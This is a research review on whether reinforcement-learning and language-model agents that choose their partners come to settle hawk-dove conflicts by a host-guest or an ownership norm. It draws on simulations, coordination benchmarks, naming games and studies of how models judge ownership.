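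A 2.5% cost would probably do less damage in Foley and colleagues' model, where weak hosts keep yielding however badly the bullies behave. In Perret and Currie's model, members lose out because all their alternatives get worse at once. A bully that can stop others from leaving is a more serious threat. Foley and colleagues assume that bullies cannot do this, and they expect bullies to cause more trouble where agents cannot change partners.

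All agents in their model are also equally free to choose their partners. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, found that people readily turned to extortion once they differed in strategic power. Colnaghi and colleagues describe strategic power as the ability to choose one's partner. So if only the stronger agents could choose, partner choice might add to their advantage.

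With f = 0.6, a bully could undo the reversal in earnings by trapping three visitors. It would earn 1 from its own visit and 0.6 from each visitor it defeated at home, for a total of 2.8 per round. The weakest host earns 2.4 in the rough calculation. If earnings also determined strength, the bully could then remain the strongest.

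## Do reinforcement-learning agents that choose partners behave this way?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Apart from the simulations by Foley and colleagues, no published experiment appears to combine hawk-dove payoffs, agents that know whether they are host or visitor, and a learned choice of partner. In many other experiments, artificial agents learn both how to act and whom to interact with, but nearly all of these use the prisoner's dilemma, which is about whether agents cooperate rather than which one yields.

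### Choosing cooperators in order to exploit them

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect, and defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) used payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. A player who defected against a cooperator got 4, and the cooperator got 0.

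The agents use Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Each agent has one neural network for picking a partner and another for playing. In every round, each agent sees every other agent's last action and picks a partner, who cannot refuse. The playing network's only input is the opponent's last action, so an agent isn't told whether it chose its opponent or was chosen.

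Agents paired at random learned to defect. After about 2,500 training episodes, agents that could choose their partners began picking those that had just cooperated and defecting against them. This exploitation declined steeply from about 5,000 episodes as its victims learned to retaliate. By about 15,000 episodes, most agents cooperated, many by playing tit-for-tat (copying the opponent's last action).

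Picking a cooperator to exploit is very close to what visitors do in Foley and colleagues' simulations. The exploitation was temporary here because an agent facing a defector earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so it learns to defect too. In the hawk-dove game, yielding is the better reply to a hawk, so the victims should learn to yield more, and the exploitation could last. This is probably the best reason in this literature to expect more sophisticated learners to reach a host-guest norm, or at least a yielding hub. The argument is based on the payoffs, though, and an agent that looked far enough ahead might still fight to teach its visitors to yield.

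### Leaving a partner without choosing the next one

Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, gave agents much less control. Their 20 Q-learners played in pairs, and after each round either partner could leave. If either did, both got new partners at random. Each agent saw only its current partner's last action, even when the partner was new. The agents learned to leave defectors and stay with cooperators, and cooperation settled at about 85%.

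*Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) removed the information about new partners. Its 20 Q-learners learned to defect in the first round with a stranger, stay with that partner, and then mostly cooperate. Cooperation reached about 75% after five million episodes.

Initial defection helps because an agent that defects and leaves after every round keeps meeting strangers that defect too. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and an episode lasts 20 rounds. The agent that keeps leaving therefore earns only 20, while two partners that defect once and then cooperate earn 1 + 19 × 3 = 58 each. But partners still have to stop defecting after the first round. Two tit-for-tat players would keep defecting until one of them chose a different action by chance. If one partner instead cooperates unconditionally from the second round, it loses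 that round to the tit-for-tat player, and both cooperate from the third.

When agents could also learn separate behaviour for the second round, most of them defected in that round as well, and cooperation fell to about 60% after ten million episodes.

These agents could see whether they were meeting a partner for the first time, and they learned a rule that depends on it. This suggests that Q-learners could also learn a rule about hosts and visitors if their inputs included the role. But a first meeting is the first for both partners, so it can't determine which of them yields. Neither experiment has a visitor, because no agent chooses its next partner.

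### How fast ties change

In Foley and colleagues' simulations, slower partner learning made the host-guest norm less common. Results from the prisoner's dilemma are less clear. Fan, Leung and Turrini (2025), in *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks*, trained 100 agents with Sarsa, which is similar to Q-learning but evaluates the actions an agent actually goes on to take. Every agent starts with a tie to every other. Either agent can cut a tie, except when it is an agent's last one, and both must agree to form a new one.

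Fan and colleagues varied how often agents reconsidered ties relative to how often they played, and ran 200 simulations for each setting.

| Tie updates per game | Final cooperation |
|---|---|
| **None** | Below 20% |
| **1 in 1,000** | About 95% |
| **1 to 6 in 100** | About 40% |
| **1 in 10 or more** | 100% |

The high figure for 1 in 1,000 surprised the researchers, because earlier models without learning had shown no similar result. They attribute it to sparse networks, since agents at that setting end up with very few ties and earlier research had found that sparse networks favour cooperation. This doesn't really explain why agents that reconsider their ties less often should end up with fewer of them. Whatever the cause, the result is a reason not to assume that slowing down partner learning always moves a population in the same direction.

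Fan and colleagues cite the 2018 hawk-dove simulations only as a model of conventions, and they argue that social dilemmas need more complex learning. Other recent work focuses on social dilemmas too. *Q-Learning-Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks* (2025), for example, also uses the prisoner's dilemma, with agents that learn how to treat each neighbor and when to replace one. Nobody has repeated the hawk-dove simulations with newer algorithms, perhaps because researchers regard conventions as the easier problem.

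### Why agents have to differ

Partner choice gives visitors an advantage only if some hosts yield more often than others. Russell, Leung and Turrini proved a similar result for cooperation in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026). They analysed policy-gradient learners, which directly adjust how likely they are to take each action, favouring actions that have brought more reward. The agents don't learn whom to play with. Under the main rule, an agent keeps its partner if both cooperated and otherwise draws a new one from the population.

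Let b be what a partner's cooperation is worth to an agent, and c what the agent gains by defecting in a single round. With two rounds per episode, agents become more cooperative on average if

b × V > 2c,

where V is the variance, across the population, in how often agents cooperate. The right-hand side is the gain from defecting twice. The left-hand side is the benefit of cooperating in the first round, which lets an agent keep a partner that also cooperated. Such a partner is more likely than a random agent to cooperate again, but only if some agents are generally more cooperative than others. When all agents are alike, a partner worth keeping is no better than a new one.

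Suppose half the agents cooperate 20% of the time and half 80%. V is then 0.09, so b must be more than 22 times c. V can never exceed 1/4, so even in the most divided population b must be more than 8 times c. (The paper gives 4 times, which doesn't follow from its formula.) Longer episodes lower this threshold. As the population becomes more cooperative, its members become more alike, which weakens the pressure to cooperate, so cooperation stops rising before it is complete. A host-guest norm doesn't have this problem, because once established it holds even if all hosts are identical.

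Many multi-agent systems may lack this variation because engineers train a single network and give every agent a copy. If the copies get the same inputs, all hosts yield equally often and V is zero. Visitors then gain nothing by choosing, so a population of copies that can see their roles should reach each norm about half the time, as it would with random visits. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction either.

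### Knowing who the partner is

In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained 32 agents with deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of actions. In one set of experiments, agents couldn't choose partners and met random neighbors on a fixed network. Denser networks led to more defection. When each possible tie existed with a probability above 20%, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. Among networks with the same number of ties, defection also spread further when the average pair of agents was fewer steps apart.

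In the other experiments, every agent could pick any other, and a separate network learned whom to pick. Son and colleagues varied how many of an opponent's past actions the agents saw, and whether they also saw its identity. Each setting had 20 runs of 200,000 rounds. When agents saw identities but only one past action, they cooperated with each other in less than 30% of meetings. With five or ten past actions, the rate rose above 50% and was not significantly different from the rate in runs without identities.

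Their explanation is that identities make learning easier for the agent that chooses. Few agents pick a known defector, so the defector only has to learn how to treat the partner it picks. Many agents pick a cooperator, so it has to learn to retaliate against each exploiter separately. A longer record of past actions makes this easier because the cooperator can recognise exploiters by their behaviour and treat them all the same way.

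This advantage is different from the biased sample of hosts, and it could also matter in the hawk-dove game. A visitor that keeps going to one host gets plenty of practice at attacking it. The host's experience is spread over many visitors, so it would be slower to learn to resist any one of them. But the experiment can't show whether a norm about roles would form, because each agent trains one playing network on both the meetings it started and those others started, and the network's inputs don't distinguish between them.

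In the runs with identities and a short record, agents concentrated their choices heavily on a few others. In the runs without identities, agents that mainly cooperated attracted partners, while those that mainly exploited others did not. The exploiters were much like the bullies in Foley and colleagues' later model, whom nobody visits.

### Conventions about words

Hubs that form and then fade also appear in a game without conflict. In *Curiosity-Driven Partner Selection Accelerates Convention Emergence in Language Games* (Leung, Turrini and Nowé, 2025), 100 Q-learners have to agree on words for 100 concepts. In each meeting, a speaker says a word for a concept and a listener guesses the concept. Both get 1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one.

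These agents prefer partners they have misunderstood before. It took about 210,000 iterations for 95% of them to share a vocabulary, compared with about 255,000 when they were paired at random. The gap was much larger on a small-world network, in which most ties are local and a few link distant agents. After 300,000 iterations, 79% of the agents that chose partners shared a vocabulary, compared with less than 2% of those that did not.

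Early in training, the agents mostly choose the same few partners, and later their choices even out. Hubs rise and fall similarly in the hawk-dove simulations, but for nearly the opposite reason. Hawk-dove visitors return to hosts with whom they did well, whereas these agents return to partners with whom they failed. They spread their choices more evenly once they understand everyone about equally well.

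Leung and colleagues found that agents that instead sought out partners they already understood did worse and ended up with many separate languages. Reward-seeking doesn't have to split up a host-guest norm this way. A word learned with one partner may mean nothing to the next, but a visitor that has learned to attack one yielding host can attack any other yielding host with the same success.

One agent speaks and the other listens, but these roles are random and don't depend on who chose whom. The agents also want the same thing, so they have no dispute for a norm to settle.

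### Agents that become aggressive or yielding

Two other experiments do involve who yields, but their agents don't choose partners. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, trained two deep Q-learners to cross a 64-by-64 grid on paths that meet head-on or at right angles. Each agent gets a reward for reaching the far side, a small penalty for every step, and a large penalty for a collision.

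One agent learned to go straight, and the other learned to step aside or wait. Reddi and Vinnicombe had expected both to make an equal effort to avoid each other, since their positions were symmetric. Whichever agent happened to find the reward first became the one that went straight. Reddi and Vinnicombe don't report the number of runs, so it is hard to say how reliably this happens.

Strictly, the game is a borderline case of hawk-dove. An agent that avoids the other gets the same payoff whether or not the other avoids it too, so x equals y. Avoiding each other would therefore be wasteful, since one detour is enough.

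*Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Rachum and colleagues, uses a proper hawk-dove game. Two doves get 0 each, two hawks lose 10 each, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gains 5 and the dove loses 2. On the scale used so far, x is about 0.53 and y about 0.67. The six agents in each population are paired at random, and each agent sees only which opponent it has been paired with. The agents learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change an agent's behaviour.

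In nearly every pair, one agent learned to attack and the other to yield. These relationships formed a pecking order in each population, with 248 different hierarchies across 300 populations. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C, and C dominating A.

This number is surprisingly low. Six agents form 15 pairs, which allows 2¹⁵ = 32,768 patterns of dominance, and only 720 of them are strict rankings. If each pair had settled dominance independently, about 98% of populations would have contained a cycle. So an agent's tendency to attack or yield must carry over from one opponent to another. Each agent's place in the ranking, however, seems to be pure chance. If about 283 populations each drew one of the 720 rankings at random, we would expect about 234 different rankings, and these populations produced 231.

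Rachum and colleagues also moved trained agents into new populations. Two trained agents were enough for four untrained ones to adopt the old hierarchy among themselves, with a median match of 80%, compared with 50% by chance. This also suggests that agents carry behaviour over from one partner to another. An untrained agent that the trained ones attack learns to yield to them, and then apparently yields to other untrained agents too.

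In both experiments, the asymmetry is between particular agents. The same crossing agent always goes first, and a dominant agent attacks a subordinate whenever they meet. Under a host-guest norm, the two would trade places depending on who was visiting. When Rachum and colleagues added noise to the information about identity, dominance weakened, which confirms that it depends on recognising the opponent. But identity was the only difference their agents could use. The crossing agents may not have had a separate cue either, because if each always starts from the same edge, a rule based on identity produces the same behaviour as one based on the starting edge. Neither experiment shows what learners would do if they could see both a role and an identity.

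### How other learners differ from Roth-Erev learners

After a fight, a Q-learner lowers its estimate of the host, so unlike a Roth-Erev learner, it becomes less likely to return. With a learning rate of 0.05, a fight lowers an estimate of 0.5 to 0.475. Q-learners should therefore abandon aggressive hosts sooner. They can also handle negative payoffs, so researchers could use them to study fights that do real harm.

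How much an agent explores may matter even more. Leung and Turrini, Fan and colleagues, and Russell and colleagues all use Boltzmann exploration, in which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to e^(κQ). Q is the option's estimated value, and κ, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the agent favours options with higher estimates. The table applies this rule to a visitor with x = 0.2 and y = 0.6 that counts only immediate payoffs. The last column assumes that one host is worth 1 to the visitor and the other 18 are worth 0.5 each.

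| κ | Attacks a host that always yields | Visits the best host |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 50% | 5% |
| **1** | 60% | 8% |
| **5** | 88% | 40% |
| **10** | 98% | 89% |

At κ = 1, visits are almost random and agents barely distinguish good actions from bad ones. Neither norm can form, even though both are equilibria. Suppose visits are random and hosts raise their probability of playing hawk by a small amount d. The advantage of hawk over dove for visitors then falls by (1 − y + x)d, or 0.6d. If visitors currently play hawk with probability h, they respond by lowering it by κ × h(1 − h) × 0.6d. Behavior in the two roles diverges only if this response is larger than d. Since h(1 − h) is at most 1/4, κ must be above 4/0.6, or about 6.7.

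The three studies set κ to 1, but their payoffs go up to 5 and their agents add up rewards over many rounds, so the differences between estimates are much larger than in a hawk-dove game with payoffs between 0 and 1. Someone who set κ to 1 in that game could find no norm and wrongly blame Q-learning.

Agents in Anastassacos and colleagues' model instead choose the option they rate highest, except for a fixed share of random choices (5% when playing and 10% when picking a partner). This rule is closer than Boltzmann exploration to the errors in Foley and colleagues' model. It could also make hubs last longer, because an agent stays with the host it rates highest until it learns from random visits that another is just as good. Under Boltzmann exploration, visits even out as soon as the estimates do.

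Many of these learners also have long horizons, whereas Roth-Erev learners respond only to the latest payoff. Son and colleagues calculate that, with their payoffs, always cooperating, always defecting and alternating are equally good against a tit-for-tat opponent when a reward in the next round counts for 20% of a reward now. When it counts for 99%, as in their experiments, always cooperating is worth 20 and always defecting −19.5. In a hawk-dove game, a learner with a long horizon might yield on purpose to attract visitors, but only if it could connect its own behaviour with later visits. That is difficult for a playing network like the one in Anastassacos and colleagues' experiment, which gets no information about its own reputation.

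The Roth-Erev agents keep separate weights for hosting and visiting, but the carry-over among Rachum and colleagues' agents suggests that a neural network handling both roles may carry the habit of yielding from one to the other. Agents that learned to yield as hosts would then tend to yield as visitors too, as a yielding hub does. The norm would take longer to form, and some populations might never form it.

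### The closest existing environment

Melting Pot, a collection of test environments for multi-agent reinforcement learning, contains a game that comes close to a direct test. In its version of chicken, agents walk around collecting items that stand for hawk or dove, and one agent starts a round by zapping another with a beam. The items each agent has collected determine how it plays. According to *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), the agent that zaps becomes the row player and its target becomes the column player, so the environment already distinguishes the agent that chose from the one that was chosen. Published scores don't appear to separate the two roles.

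Separating them would help, but it wouldn't be enough, because agents can watch each other collect items before they choose. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) recommends that an agent that wants to play hawk look for others it has seen collecting dove. Zappers would then mostly be hawks and their targets mostly doves, even if nobody followed a norm about who started the meeting. (The "visitors" in Melting Pot are something else again, namely newcomers to a population that other agents already occupy.)

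A better test would hide each agent's action until both have chosen, and tell each agent whether it is the host or the visitor. After training, the experimenter would pair agents at random, hide their identities, and check whether the same agent yields as a host and attacks as a visitor.

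## Can language-model agents settle who yields, and which norms do they start from?

The learners in Foley and colleagues' simulations start with no knowledge of property or hospitality. Language-model agents are large language models that act in an environment, on somebody's behalf or in an experiment. They have already learned from human text, which contains many rules about who owns what and how to treat a guest.

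Language-model agents also adapt differently from Roth-Erev learners. A Roth-Erev learner that forgets 1% per update loses almost all trace of its starting inclinations within a thousand updates. A language model in use normally keeps the same network weights, so it keeps its starting inclinations. It adapts through its context, the text it receives before each decision, which may include a record of earlier meetings. If somebody deletes that record, the agent returns to its starting inclinations.

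No published experiment seems to have tested language models in a hawk-dove game with host and visitor roles. The closest evidence comes from games without roles, groups that agree on names, and judgments about ownership.

### Copies of the same model

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether copies of one model can coordinate without communicating. They used two frontier models hosted by their developers and 11 smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download. They told each copy only the payoffs and that the other player ran the same model. Each copy played a single round and had to maximise its own reward. The researchers rotated the action labels so that a habit of picking the first option would not look like coordination. They ran about 53,000 tests, including some games between teams.

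Scores run from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best. A score of 0 means the copies did as well together as in the game's symmetric equilibrium with the lowest payoff, where both follow the same strategy. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven kinds of two-player game. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four kinds and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three. Several open-weight models did well when both copies gained by doing the same thing, but scored below −0.5 in anti-coordination games, where the players must act differently.

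The simplest anti-coordination game shows why thinking alike is a handicap. Two players each choose one of two actions, and each earns 1 if their choices differ and 0 otherwise. If two identical copies independently pick the first action with probability q, they differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1/2. The mixed equilibrium gives 1/2 and is scored as 0, so identical copies can't score above 0. A score below −0.5 means that each copy picks the same favorite action more than 85% of the time.

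By this reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna's score of at least 0.86 in anti-coordination is surprisingly high. The limit isn't exact for the benchmark's games, which had up to ten actions and uneven payoffs, but it is hard to see how indistinguishable copies could score so far above it. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the open-weight models' failures to the lack of a signal or player index that would break the tie. But they also describe querying the copies as Player 1 and Player 2. If the prompts revealed which copy was which, the hosted models may have used that difference, for instance by giving the first action to Player 1.

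The roles of host and visitor would give two copies such a difference, and thinking alike should then help them settle on the same norm.

The scores for chicken are harder to interpret. Most open-weight models scored close to 0, although the full range was −0.21 to 0.76. A high score could mean either that one copy yielded and the other attacked or that both yielded, because with x = 0.2 and y = 0.6, two doves earn 1.2 together, the same as a hawk and a dove. Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, scored 0.76 in chicken but below −0.5 in anti-coordination, so its copies probably both yielded in chicken.

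### Why copies might share instead

Agents that know they are copies of each other may have a good reason to yield to each other. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) models an agent that expects similar agents to change their behavior when it changes its own. The paper proves that exact copies reasoning this way must choose whichever strategy has the highest payoff when everyone follows it.

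In the hawk-dove game, if both copies play dove with probability p, each earns

p²y + p(1 − p)(1 + x).

With x = 0.2 and y = 0.6, this keeps rising until p = 1. Both copies then always yield and earn 0.6, the same average as under either norm. With y = 0.4, the best choice is p = 0.75, which earns 0.45, while a norm about roles would average 0.6. So copies that reason like this can do without roles when y is at least (1 + x)/2, but would gain from roles when y is lower.

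Real models only partly follow this theory. Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a percentage for how similar their partner was to them. In the prisoner's dilemma, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% but not at all at 100%. In chicken, the percentage affected the models' choices mostly when it was low.

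Who yields can depend on which models the two agents run. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, had ten open-weight models play one-shot chicken. IBM's Granite 4.1 8B attacked in 96% of its games, while the 3B and 30B versions never attacked. If the 8B model always visited the 3B model, an observer might report a norm that hosts yield to guests, but the 3B model would yield just as readily when it was the visitor.

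Yielding was a successful strategy in this group. Granite 4.1 3B had the highest average score in chicken, at 87.5 out of 100, compared with 69.6 for the 8B version, which presumably got into fights with other aggressive models. Differences this large would also provide the variation among hosts that partner choice needs to favor visitors.

### Repeated chicken

When the same two agents keep meeting, they could settle who yields by taking turns. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in ten-round games between copies of the same model. Their hawk-dove game had payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, five times those in the example with x = 0.2 and y = 0.6.

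Two of the models nearly always alternated between yielding and attacking, but mostly chose the same action as their partner. Without messages, both agents switched actions every round in 583 of 600 pairs of Qwen 2.5 7B and in 526 of 599 pairs of Granite 3.3 8B. In 88% of these Qwen pairs and 80% of these Granite pairs, both agents yielded in one round and both attacked in the next. On the scale used here, this pattern earns each agent 0.3 per round, slightly less than the 1/3 they would each get by randomising. Taking turns would have earned each agent 0.6 per round.

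The Qwen agents seem to have had a habit of switching actions. Agents would also alternate if they always chose the best reply to their partner's last move, since they would attack after both had yielded and yield after a fight. But this probably doesn't explain the Qwen pairs, because they alternated just as persistently in a game where one action was always better. When both agents in a pair start with the same action, they see the same history, so they can't use it to decide which of them should break the pattern.

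In another condition, each agent could send a short, non-binding message before every round. Switching in the hawk-dove game fell by 52 percentage points. Mutual cooperation (in hawk-dove, both agents yielding) rose by 26 to 30 points across the study's four games. So the messages mostly helped the agents share the prize rather than decide who takes it.

Larger models can also fail to take turns. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-4 in a game where two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. GPT-4 chose its own preferred option in every round, whereas people typically take turns. Prompting it to think about its partner helped. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this is weak evidence about current models.

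Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) did change the weights in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. They trained pairs of agents based on Gemma 2 2B on repeated chicken, using PPO, as in the dominance experiments with reinforcement learners. When one agent went straight and the other swerved, the first got 3 and the second got 1. The pair settled on this outcome in each of ten runs. Each player averaged 2.00 across the runs, so each must have been the one going straight in about half of them. As in the dominance experiments, the asymmetry was between individuals, and which agent got the higher payoff was a matter of luck.

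Garcia Segura and colleagues then gave one agent an advantage. The ordinary learner updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The other agent, called a shaper, updated only after five episodes and saw a running count of past outcomes, so it could learn how its behavior changed the ordinary learner. The shaper quickly stopped swerving, and the ordinary learner learned to yield. The shaper earned 2.98 per round and the ordinary learner 1.01. The extra information alone did not produce this result.

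Hosts can learn to yield to a visitor that keeps attacking, but visitors can also learn to yield to a stubborn host. If one company's agents kept learning from their meetings while another's were fixed, the learning agents might end up yielding to the fixed ones, both as hosts and as visitors. This could reinforce or counteract the bias that partner choice creates.

### Finding the obvious answer

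People often coordinate without communicating by choosing whatever stands out, which game theorists call a focal point. Two people who must name the same number between 1 and 100 might both say 50. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The instructions were to give either any answer or the answer a partner would choose.

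When not asked to coordinate, the models agreed with each other more than people did. Their advantage shrank when coordination was the goal, and people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions. Some of the models' success therefore comes from shared habits, which help them match each other's choices but not divide roles.

More reasoning didn't help. At higher reasoning settings, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then picked the first option on the list, which was useless because the order was random. Models did much better when asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, matching or outperforming people.

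Arithmetic can also make an option stand out. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) includes DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning in a game where both players had to pick the same number from 2 to 10, and every number was equally good. The model picked 6 because it is the middle number. But there is no middle between the ownership norm and the host-guest norm, and their payoffs are the same, so agents would need a cue from outside the game, and human custom is the obvious source.

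The Bargaining Table, one of Aharon and colleagues' games, is close to a dispute over property. Two players sit at different positions on a 9-by-9 board, and each decides who should get each disk. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player gets its value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. Unlike in hawk-dove, both players yielding is as bad as both claiming the disk.

GPT-oss-120B played against recorded human choices and performed about as well as a strategy that gives each disk to the nearer player. Under the ordinary prompt, it averaged 28.5 points and the humans averaged 32.0. The smaller GPT-oss-20B also averaged 28.5, but the humans averaged only 18.8 against it, probably because it claimed disks that they also claimed. When both players claim a disk that would otherwise have gone to the human, the human loses 120% of the disk's value and the model loses 20%.

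The rule that the nearer agent gets the object resembles an ownership norm, since it favors whoever already has the closer connection to the object. The payoffs suggest that a model can make reasonable concessions when a situation includes a familiar cue, but they don't prove that GPT-oss-120B followed this rule.

### How groups of agents form conventions

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) uses the naming game to study whole populations. Two agents meet, each picks a name from a list, and both gain if the names match. Agents use their memory of recent meetings to guess which name the next partner will pick. The populations arrived at shared names without any central authority.

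Some names won more often than others even though individual agents had shown no preference for them. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. As a hypothetical example of how it can happen, suppose agents start out choosing A and B equally often, but after a mismatch, those that chose B switch 60% of the time and those that chose A switch 40%. Each mismatch then adds 0.2 A-choosers on average, so A will usually win. Asking one agent for its first choice would not reveal the bias.

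The same could be true of norms about who yields. A model that shows no preference between host and visitor when asked a single question might still favor one side because of how it reacts to experience, as the Roth-Erev learners do.

Language-model agents can also settle much faster than those learners. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the quickest model reached agreement 28 times faster than a classical naming-game simulation, which took a median of 2,076 interactions. The model therefore needed about 74 interactions, or six per agent in a population of 24. In the hawk-dove simulations, hubs peaked after each agent had made about 5,000 visits. Language-model agents that settle after about six interactions each might adopt a norm before they have learned whom to visit.

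### Agents that refuse to switch

Ashery and colleagues also found that a committed minority, a group that never changes its choice, can overturn an established convention. In comparable human experiments, the minority had to make up about 25% of the population. In the benchmarking study, two models switched with a minority of 20%, five needed 30% or more, and two kept their convention at every share tested. Two others had not formed a convention.

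The share of committed agents needed to change a rule about who yields depends on the payoffs. In a population that follows the ownership norm, with x = 0.2 and y = 0.6, a visitor does better by attacking if hosts yield more than a third of the time. If meetings are random, committed agents who follow the host-guest norm, and so yield as hosts, must therefore make up more than a third of the population. Once the other visitors start to attack, their hosts do better by yielding, and the norm flips. A smaller group would be enough if visitors could seek out the committed hosts. This calculation assumes that agents respond to payoffs, which the models that never gave up their convention may not do.

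### Beliefs, memory and networks

*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) reports 432 naming games on fixed networks of 16 agents, each with three neighbors. The agents were based on Gemini 2.0 Flash and remembered their last two, five or ten meetings. At every memory length, their choices fit fictitious play better than reinforcement learning. In fictitious play, an agent predicts its partner's choice from partners' past choices and picks the best reply.

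If this also holds in the hawk-dove game, visitors might learn to attack sooner. After sharing with a host, a visitor that forms beliefs would notice that attacking would have earned more, while a Roth-Erev learner would not. The biased sample would still matter, because a visitor that keeps returning to yielding hosts overestimates how often hosts in general yield. But players in the naming game want the same thing, so agents might not learn this way when their interests conflict.

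Longer memory made agreement harder. In networks without tight clusters, the share of successful meetings at the end fell from 99.6% with a memory of two to 85.2% with a memory of ten, because agents held on to outdated information. In more clustered networks, several conventions tended to persist, with neighbors agreeing among themselves but not with the rest of the network. A population of language-model agents could likewise end up with an ownership norm in one part and a host-guest norm in another.

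However, agents need some memory to reach agreement. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) kept all weights fixed, so agents could adapt only through the record in their prompts. None of the 45 runs without that record ended in agreement. Every run with the record reached full agreement at some point, though some later lost that agreement.

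Saab and Abdallah also had a controller pair agents whose preferences over names were similar. Only 21 of 189 runs ended in agreement, and none sustained agreement through the last 20 rounds. When the controller made the same number of pairs at random, 78 runs ended in agreement. So partner choice can prevent a population from agreeing if it keeps groups apart. Visitors looking for hosts that yield would have less reason to stay within their own group.

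### Who do the models think owns it?

*Who Owns That?* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on which norms these agents start from. The researchers described 42 ownership disputes to 108 people in China and to 24 model configurations. Each respondent divided 100 points among the claimants according to how strongly the object belonged to each.

The models resembled people about as closely as people resembled each other, with average similarities of 0.698 and 0.700 on a scale where 1 means identical answers. The models resembled each other more closely, at 0.829. They also divided ownership more evenly than people did, averaging 0.788 against 0.506 on a measure that runs from 0, when one claimant gets everything, to 1, when all get the same. With two claimants, that would be a split of roughly 76 to 24 for the models and 89 to 11 for people.

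One scenario sets a finder against the person who controls the place. A landowner asks a worker to till a field, and the worker digs up a jar of old coins that the owner didn't know about. This would be the most useful case here, but Xiao and colleagues don't report its result separately.

A similar dispute concerns a cottage whose owner inherited it but doesn't live there. Somebody who thinks it is abandoned moves in, repairs it and stays for many years, until the neighbors regard that person as the owner. People typically gave the absent owner 89 points, but models gave 45, slightly favoring the occupant. The occupant is like a visitor because they came to somebody else's place, but after so many years they also have the possession that an ownership norm protects.

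In a third scenario, somebody uncovers a piece of amber on a public beach, but a wave carries it off before they can pick it up. Someone else later finds and takes it. People typically gave the second finder all 100 points. One group of models gave the second finder 40 points, and the other gave 70. So the models don't consistently favor whoever came first or whoever holds the object, but they tend to give each person something.

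In related scenarios, the models gave a later holder 16 points more when others recognized that person as the owner, while people gave about 4 points less. Models might therefore readily accept an established norm, whichever side it favors.

### Which norm would they start from?

These results point more towards sharing than towards either norm. Models tend to split ownership, they yield to each other more when they exchange messages, and copies of a model have a reason to share if they expect to act alike. But it is uncertain whether models' judgments predict their behavior, because Xiao and colleagues did not test whether a model that gives a claimant 30 points would leave that claimant anything in an actual dispute.

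Wording could easily change which norm the agents start from. The labels "owner" and "intruder" suggest property, while "host" and "guest" suggest hospitality, even if the payoffs are the same. People in the laboratory coordinated on possession without hearing the word, and models that learned from human writing may do so too. Agents therefore seem most likely to start from an ownership norm when one of them clearly holds something first, and from a host-guest norm when the situation resembles a social visit. These are predictions, since nobody seems to have compared the two descriptions in the same game.

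If agents start by sharing, experience should change their behavior fairly easily, since either side can gain by attacking. Sharing initially favors neither side, and partner choice could move the population towards the host-guest norm, as it does with simple learners. Agents that yield on principle, or because they expect their copies to do the same, might keep sharing anyway.

An ownership norm would be harder to dislodge. A visitor's training might count for as much as ten remembered meetings, with the host yielding in only one. The visitor would combine this with its actual memories to estimate whether the next host will yield. The table shows what happens with x = 0.2 and y = 0.6 if the host yielded in every meeting the visitor actually remembers.

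| Meetings in memory | Estimated chance that the host yields | Hawk earns | Dove earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10% | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| **2** | 25% | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| **5** | 40% | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| **10** | 55% | 0.55 | 0.42 |

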